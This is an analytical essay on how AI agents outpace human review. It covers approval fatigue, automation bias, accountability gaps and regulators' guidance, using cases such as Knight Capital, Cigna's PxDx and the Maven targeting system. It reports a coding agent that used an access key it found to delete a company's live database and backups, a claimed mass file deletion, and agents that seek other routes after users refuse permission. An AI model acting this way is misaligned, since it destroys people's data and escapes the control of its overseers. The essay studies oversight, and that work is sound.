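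Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two people each miss one bad refusal in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss only about one in a hundred. Two copies of an agent with the same blind spot might both miss nearly one in ten.

The same problem can affect a whole industry. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a late 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which the three largest model providers accounted for over 40 percent of use. The group describes a hypothetical case in which many companies let AI agents manage their cash. If the agents run on similar models, they could all decide to withdraw money from the same bank at once. Each company could be supervising its own agent and still fail to anticipate the run. In March 2023, human depositors withdrew about 42 billion dollars from Silicon Valley Bank in a day, even though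 they had to read the alarming messages first.

Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that in long plans, early errors compound over every later step. If a task has 50 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of going right, and nothing corrects a mistake, about 60 percent of attempts will finish without an error.

In the refund example, one agent found a similar photograph online and another reported this as "probable fraud". Suppose the refund agent saves that phrase in the customer's record. A month later, a copy of the refund agent reads the record and refuses a claim for a toaster, then a third agent closes the customer's account. A reviewer who compares the closure with the record will find that the closure follows the policy. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would have to trace the closure back to the kettle photograph,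 which might take 15 minutes instead of 3. If every check took that long, the staff could check only 80 claims an hour, or 1.3 percent of the total.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its trading software ran faster than its staff could diagnose a fault. The software was an ordinary automated system, not an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

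The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. The eighth server still contained a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that switched on the new feature on the other servers switched on the old routine on this one. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that signaled to this routine that an order was complete, and had never retested the routine, so it kept trading.

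While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Losses averaged about 10 million dollars a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits and fell behind when trading volume was high.

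Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old routine on those servers too. Detection was quick, but most of the damage came afterwards, while people were looking for the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC (2013) announced a 12 million dollar settlement, its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

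### A database deleted in nine seconds

AI agents have since caused damage even faster. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment but ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live data, according to founder Jeremy Crane in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the latest backups, which were on the same volume.

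Railway, which hosted the data, gave its version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access key on the user's computer that gave it control over the entire account. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Crane at first reported that three months of reservations were gone. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

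A single PocketOS employee could have quickly rejected the deletion if the agent had asked, but no one can notice, understand and interrupt an action within nine seconds. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make matters worse.

A case from September 2026 involved many more actions, but the evidence for it is weaker. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,218 files, or about 470 a second if the numbers are right. The developer made the claim in a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

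### The Maven targeting system

The US military used AI to select targets at high volume in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software and also uses Anthropic's Claude, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to suggest targets and ways of striking them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 by 6 April, as Manson and Chang reported in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*.

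A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each one can't be worked out from that average, because teams work in parallel and can prepare targets before a war begins. If 50 teams had worked throughout the day, each could have spent 72 minutes on each of its targets. Calculating the coverage would require knowing how many people checked targets and how long they took, which a count of strikes doesn't include.

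Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the time available for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system also reduces the number of people involved. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. That work was producing targets, and an army could in principle reassign the people it saves to checking them. But if it cuts staff while striking more targets, a smaller share of those targets is likely to be checked.

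#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. US officials have told reporters that US forces were involved. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November 2026, so the explanations below rest largely on anonymous sources.

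The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, a fence separated the two. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but used a tool that was not connected to the military's official target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, people reviewed the building several times, but no one updated that database. The procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

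Two reports connect the error to the pace of the campaign. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were built into the platform for developing targets, and analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that the military had added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, which greatly increased the material to review.

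Pentagon investigators also found that excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Military personnel had apparently expected Maven to identify old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, the military's supplier, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the military and Palantir each left it to the other to check for old or inconsistent intelligence.

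Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Manson and Chang that the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision". He thought the military had followed it in this case, but said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. A final human decision would establish who approved the strike, but not that this person had looked at a recent picture of the building. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned in the same article that targeting could become so fast that human approval is little more than a "rubber stamp".

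None of this proves that AI caused the strike. Militaries have made similar mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls that a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The record was wrong years before the war, so a slower campaign might have relied on it and hit the same school. But the reported warnings gave people a chance to correct the record, and having more targets to prepare left them less time to act on each warning. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing military tasks.

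### Automation without case-by-case review

For decades, software has made large numbers of decisions that no one reviews individually. Spam filters sort billions of emails, and banks' computers approve card payments while the customer waits. If almost no human coverage is acceptable for these systems, the refund agent's 6.7 percent might seem more than enough.

Low coverage is not a failure in itself. An article on Mondaq, a website for professional commentary, rates agents by the consequences of what they can do and by their complexity, meaning roughly how hard it is for a person to understand in time what they are doing. The article treats agents that manage a mailbox as a fairly minor concern, because people can usually recover from their mistakes, and agents that make payments, give regulated advice or act in the physical world as a much greater one.

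A decision with serious consequences can still be fairly safe if someone can reverse it in time, but some decisions, such as a missile strike, can't be reversed. In the PocketOS case, the same deletion could be reversed for 48 hours if made through Railway's website, but took effect immediately through the route the agent used. Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the error. A spam filter leaves a misplaced email in a folder where its owner can find it, but a customer who believes a wrongful refusal may never ask the retailer to reconsider.

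The Mondaq article also argues that traditional software is predictable once tested, whereas agents built on generative AI are not. This is only partly convincing, because the software at Knight and in Robodebt followed fixed instructions and still did enormous damage. Predictable software is safe to run unsupervised only if someone has tested the version in use and checked that its rule is a good one.

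The more important difference is how many kinds of action a system can take. If software can only pay or refuse a refund, the retailer can run it on 10,000 old claims, count the mistakes and estimate fairly well how it will handle similar claims next week. Reviewing the rule then replaces much of the work of reviewing each case. But if the retailer also gives the agent an email account to ask customers for better photographs, the old claims are no longer a sufficient test. The retailer can still use them to measure how often the agent pays the wrong person, but not to predict whether it will, for example, write to a customer's employer.

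## What human reviewers do when the volume is high

An organisation that cannot predict what its agent will do often has a person approve the agent's actions. The coverage formula assumes that this person properly checks whatever they approve, but people who get many requests in a row often stop checking. Writers on AI agents call this approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

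Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most such requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. But the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, which suggests that most of them were recognisably dangerous. The artificial setting does not easily explain the decline over a session either, because it stayed the same throughout. (The testers who got through 50 requests may, however, have been less careful from the start.)

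### How a check becomes a formality

Automation bias is the usual explanation for poor checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, but notes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Reviewers are more prone to the bias when the system has a good record. If the refund agent gets 99 claims in 100 right, a reviewer who approves everything unread will also be right 99 percent of the time. A careful reviewer will usually spend three minutes on a claim only to confirm the agent's decision, and after a few hundred claims this may feel pointless.

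Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether such trust forms quickly. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had actually chosen, and participants had to say whether it was correct. Some participants saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, so the result is weak evidence about a reviewer who has seen thousands.

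The experiment also required some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work led them to reject fewer figures than participants who only had to click "incorrect". They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. Requiring corrections is still a bad choice where a missed error does more harm than a needless correction.

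Employees can face discipline for departing from an algorithm's prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes how naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. In 2023, the company wanted patients' stays to be within 1 percent of the prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, which made it risky for them to side with a patient's doctor over the algorithm.

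The main burden of refusing a coding agent's request is having to answer more requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission, so refusing one command may lead to a request to run a different one.

Reviewers also need information to check a decision against. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line and little else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run.

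The same paper analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking for approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80. Because the analysis covers only reports of problems, it cannot show how often user review works.

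Evidence on whether time pressure causes automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier experiments disagree and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In the emissions experiment, the time people took was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy, but slower participants did better once Beck and colleagues controlled for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Time pressure does limit what people can look at, whether or not it changes how much they trust a machine.

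Even with enough time and evidence, a reviewer may lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though those rules were on every screen. Automation could make this problem worse. The retailer's first reviewers probably used to decide claims themselves and know what a faked photograph looks like, but their successors will only have confirmed or overruled an agent's decisions. Beck and colleagues showed how much a lack of understanding matters, but they did not test whether people lose skills in this way.

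Review can fail in ways other than deference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier practice. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave participants case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

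Ben Green later reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in a 2022 paper that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give governments false reassurance about adopting faulty tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a 2024 report for a US federal advisory body, Karanicolas likewise called putting a human in the loop an unsatisfactory safeguard, because human review "is not always meaningful".

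### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 percent.

Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

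An approval rate of 97 percent looks like inattention, but it could also mean that nearly all the requests were good. The share of requests that users refuse depends on three unknown quantities:

refusal rate = (share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests refused) + (share that are good × share of good requests refused)

Very different situations can produce a refusal rate of 3 percent:

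| Requests that are bad | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 100 percent | none | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 2.9 percent | about 3 percent |
| 20 percent | 15 percent | none | 3 percent |

Users in the first row are perfect reviewers. In the second row, they miss most of the bad requests, and nearly everything they refuse is harmless. In the third, the agent makes bad requests very often, and users approve most of them.

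Anthropic thinks many users approve requests reflexively, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. It points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to object to some things. This is suggestive, but plans leave more room for differences of taste than commands do, and a user might reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design. Measuring how many bad requests people miss requires knowing which requests are bad, as the experimenters did when they planted one.

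A high approval rate is also weak evidence of consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that software should not assume from this that they want the same decision made automatically in future.

The figures for running without approval are ambiguous too, because experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They do so in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in (being on the loop). But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to give the agent missing technical information or corrections. Much of this is ordinary steering, and it does not show that the same users would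 stop a dangerous command in time.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Users of a coding agent at least see the command they are approving, but ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected claims without opening the patient's file.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considered it appropriate. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for rejection and sent it to a doctor, who signed off on rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took about ten seconds.

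Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. That comes to about 100 hours of work, which would have taken 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly spreadsheet showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

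PxDx is more than a decade old and works by matching codes, so it is much simpler than an AI agent. It mainly made claims cheaper to reject. An ordinary rejection went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small claim. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. They estimated that the company would reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. In another internal document, Cigna predicted that only 5 percent of people would appeal against a PxDx rejection.

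Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of those who did. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". On its website, it says that PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already received the care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

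This defence is partly right. If a claim has the wrong code, spotting the mismatch takes no medical judgement, and ProPublica's figures don't show how many of the rejections were wrong. But a doctor signed the letter telling van Terheyden that his test was not "medically necessary", which implied a medical judgement about his case. More time would have fixed this only if the doctor had also opened the file.

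Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that it had rejected claims in bulk without meaningful medical review, and the case is still in court. In late March 2025, a judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denial of benefits but let other parts of the case continue (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The two sides proposed January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna's response, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

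### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples, in a 2019 paper, is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and a few minutes to work out what was wrong, and they stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

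High volume can put a reviewer in a similar position even without an emergency. Stanford Law School gives the example of an imaging model that lets a hospital process many more scans. The clinician remains formally responsible for every scan, but the conditions needed to exercise that responsibility get worse.

The refund agent shows what this does to blame. Suppose the retailer decides that 6.7 percent coverage looks bad and orders its 20 staff to approve all 6,000 claims an hour, which gives them 12 seconds for each. Suppose also that the agent gets 1 percent of claims wrong, a three-minute check catches 90 percent of errors, and a 12-second glance catches 10 percent. (These rates are invented, though the last is not far from the result for Anthropic's testers.)

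| Wrong decisions per hour | Proper checks of 400 claims | Glances at all 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by staff | 3.6 | 6 |
| Approved by staff | 0.4 | 54 |
| Never reviewed | 56 | 0 |

The glances catch slightly more errors, so the retailer could honestly call the new policy an improvement. But the staff now approve 54 wrong decisions an hour instead of fewer than one, or about 22 per employee over an eight-hour day. The 56 errors that went unreviewed under the old policy were plainly a result of how many staff the retailer chose to employ. Now the refusal of the kettle claim is logged as a particular employee's decision.

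Scale compression can therefore cause accountability displacement. The reviewer has too little time to check, but the record of their approval draws attention away from the people who set the pace. A reviewer who is asked for an explanation can fairly answer that they had 12 seconds, and the customer still does not know why the agent refused the claim.

Displaced accountability can in turn raise the volume further, because a manager who will not have to answer for the errors has less reason to slow the agent down or hire more staff. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that having doctors review each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them.

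Santoro (2026) describes a related problem, the "oversight fallacy", in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* An organisation attaches accountability to the outputs that people review, but the important choices come earlier, in what the system optimises and which data it uses. The retailer's reviewers can overturn a refusal but cannot change the rule about blurred photographs.

Reviewers sometimes deserve some of the blame, though they can still end up with far more than their share. A doctor who signs 60,000 rejections in a month knows that they have not read the files. PNHP, a US doctors' group, republished an account of a Cigna doctor named Day, who read guidelines, medical studies and patients' records before deciding whether to deny coverage. Her colleagues could presumably have done the same, but Day cleared fewer cases than many of them, and Cigna tracked its doctors'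 speed.

### When review works

Professionals may review more carefully than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and similar studies that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the outcome and an incentive to finish quickly.

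*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public changed their answer to follow incorrect advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. The groups differ in more than training, so the experiment cannot show that training caused the gap.

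Both rates are much lower than the 86 percent of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the people in the West Point study formed their own judgement before they saw the machine's, while a reviewer at the retailer sees the agent's decision first.

Reviewers also do better when they have the information they need to check the AI's work. In the emissions experiment, participants had the source table on the same screen as the AI's figure, spent a little under a minute on each figure, and caught about four-fifths of the simple errors. However, four of the last seven figures were wrong, which probably kept participants alert, whereas the refund staff would find about one error in 100 claims.

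Some other plausible remedies helped less. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. This did not improve accuracy, though a larger bonus might have. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI that was usually right, and giving them useful assistance proved difficult.

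Asking people for approval less often does not guarantee that they will review each request more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules about what an agent could always do, could never do, or had to ask about. They received fewer requests to approve actions that overstepped the task than people using two other designs, but they approved a larger share of those requests. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Of their 140 rules, 114 told the agent to ask, which only postponed the decision.

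The evidence on authority to refuse comes from practice rather than experiments. In 2023, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, mostly for older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests to approve care. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients appealed about 12 percent of these denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this does not mean 80 percent of all denials were wrong. But it suggests that a second review often changes the result when the reviewer has the authority to reverse the first decision.

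The doctor who finally decided van Terheyden's case had that power, had the full medical record, and did not work for Cigna. The decision came seven months after the blood test.

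## How regulators describe the two risks

Since January 2026, governments and regulators in several countries have published advice on AI agents. Most warn that responsibility may become unclear and that agents may act faster than people can supervise them. They disagree about what causes these problems and how much human review can achieve. Almost none of this advice is legally binding, but some of these bodies can punish breaches of existing rules.

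### Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for organisations that want to deploy AI agents. Singapore Legal Advice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes it as "a set of guidelines". IMDA published an updated version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

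IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons why accountability becomes harder to assign. First, agents work out their own steps, so responsibilities designed for a fixed workflow no longer fit. Second, many parties help build and run an agent, "diffusing accountability". They include the model's developer, the makers of the agent's tools, the deployer and the users. In May, IMDA lengthened the list by separating companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them. It also warned of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management and become hard to trace to their origin.

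IMDA holds that the deploying organisation and the people who oversee its agents remain accountable. It suggests how a company might divide the work between senior decision makers, product teams, cyber security teams and users. But a customer whose claim is refused would still need to know which group has to explain the refusal. A case study from the accountancy firm PwC comes closer to answering this. PwC's system for drafting reports has a "use case owner" who remains accountable for its responsible use, even though three other groups also have duties.

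The framework also lists "speed and volume" as a risk, in a part IMDA added in May. Agents decide so quickly that an unauthorised action is difficult to detect and prevent before it does harm. People who have to watch agents continuously can develop automation bias and alert fatigue. IMDA concludes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

The Australian Signals Directorate and the other Five Eyes cyber security agencies published their joint guidance in May 2026. It gives governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies general advice, mainly about security. The agencies divide the risks of agents into five classes, one of which is "accountability risks". They attribute these risks to the systems' design, which "can obscure what caused a particular action". In their example, several agents work together to approve payments and an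 error occurs. Each agent made a small part of the decision, so it is difficult to establish which component or design choice caused the error.

This is mostly a problem of traceability. Even if an engineer proved that a particular agent had caused the wrong payment, the organisation would still have to decide which person is accountable for it. The agencies tell organisations to assign accountability for errors and to define "risk ownership" in their policies, but they do not specify whether the owner should be an executive, an engineer or the employee who gave the instruction.

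The agencies also class speed as an accountability risk. They warn that agents' processes "can outpace human monitoring capability", which may allow malicious behaviour and invented facts to go unnoticed. Reading the logs afterwards may not help much, because long chains of reasoning produce large and repetitive records. The grouping makes sense if accountability means being able to reconstruct what happened, since obscure design and excessive speed both make that harder. But a retailer that relied on this grouping might wrongly conclude that better logs would solve both problems.

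### Canada and Australia on their own agencies

The Government of Canada's undated guide gives federal departments practical guidance on agents. Departments must separately consider whether Canada's directive on automated decisions applies to them. The guide lists accountability and traceability among the main risks of agents. It says little about why these risks arise but is much more specific about who is accountable. Accountability "always ultimately rests with the designated human owner", including for any further agents that the agent uses. If the owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or switch off the agent.

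Canada describes how the volume problem affects reviewers. Workload pressure can lead employees to rely too much on an agent over time, until they treat its recommendations as decisions. Canada therefore says departments should plan how much oversight an agent will need and how they will resource it, and address "human-in-the-loop fatigue" in the plan.

In one of the guide's case studies, an agent that drafts replies to members of the public also starts closing their cases during a surge in demand, and some people receive incomplete service. In the well-run version, the agent has permission only to draft. When it triggers closures anyway, the system alerts the staff, who reopen the cases. This corrects the wrongful closures, but if employees have to send every reply themselves, drafts will pile up during the surge. The case study does not give the number of employees available to send them.

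Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) sets technical standards for the federal government's use of AI. On 4 June 2026, it announced the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* (DTA, 2026). DTA describes the addendum as best practice guidance but expects agencies to apply it, and introduces some of the criteria with the word "must".

According to DTA, "unclear accountability" is one of the risks of using AI without proper governance. DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* addresses this by making agents responsible for carrying out tasks and a human accountable for the resulting decisions, "even where decisions are made autonomously across multiple steps". This fits Bovens's definition fairly well. But the criterion does not require the accountable person to have the power to stop or change the agent. An agency could comply by naming someone with little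 control over the agent, who would then be in Elish's moral crumple zone.

The DTA presents speed and volume mainly as benefits. It expects agents to improve public services by making decisions "at greater scale and speed", particularly where there are many cases to handle. It acknowledges that autonomy can bring "oversight challenges" but does not connect them to the number of decisions. Robodebt was also a high-volume public service, and its volume was part of the reason its faulty rule did so much harm.

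### The UK's regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Their foresight paper of 31 March 2026, *The Future of Agentic AI*, has the weakest status of the documents discussed here. It "should not be taken as an indication of current or future policy", but *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, a summary by lawyers on Mondaq, suggests that businesses should heed it. According to the summary, the paper calls for real human involvement in decisions with significant consequences, rather than rubber-stamping, and for clear thresholds at which an agent must defer to a person.

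The same regulators later issued a joint statement on personal agents, which shop or deal with businesses on a consumer's behalf. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), they warned that agents may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones", such as fraud and misleading recommendations. They emphasized how quickly harm can spread and did not mention overworked reviewers, perhaps because only the consumer is likely to review a personal agent's purchases.

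A later DRCF report on consumers and AI found that responsibility is harder to establish for agents than for other AI systems, particularly when several are involved. Consumers seem wary of handing over decisions. In one survey the report cites, 66 percent trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11 percent trusted it to place an order.

On 16 November, the four regulators also wrote to ministers, saying that companies should meet the applicable requirements before launching a personal agent and assess later changes to the product against the same requirements. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains why the later changes matter. A retailer might let an agent check the status of an order but want to assess separately an update that lets it request refunds. If the supplier can switch on the new feature by itself, the retailer may have to answer for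 a feature it never approved.

#### The Financial Conduct Authority

In December 2025, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that agentic AI brings new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace", as quoted in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA did not plan any AI-specific rules and intended to rely on existing ones, including the regime that makes senior managers personally responsible for their areas.

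In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and the level of accountability it expects. In July, an FCA review of AI in retail finance nonetheless found that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) asks how long that can last once "the human in the loop disappears".

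The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. They create no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), but they draw on the FCA's supervision of firms, evidence that the other documents mostly lack. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Deploying tools before deciding how to govern them is a more ordinary cause of such gaps than opaque reasoning or long delegation chains, and a firm can avoid it without any technical advance.

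On 24 November, the FCA said it expects firms to understand how much autonomy their AI agents have and to control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed and scale, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent.

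The "in real time" standard is hard to meet, since a person reading alerts could not have kept up with Knight Capital's losses. The FCA appears to leave firms to work out how to meet it.

The ICO is further behind and plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*).

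### The Financial Stability Board

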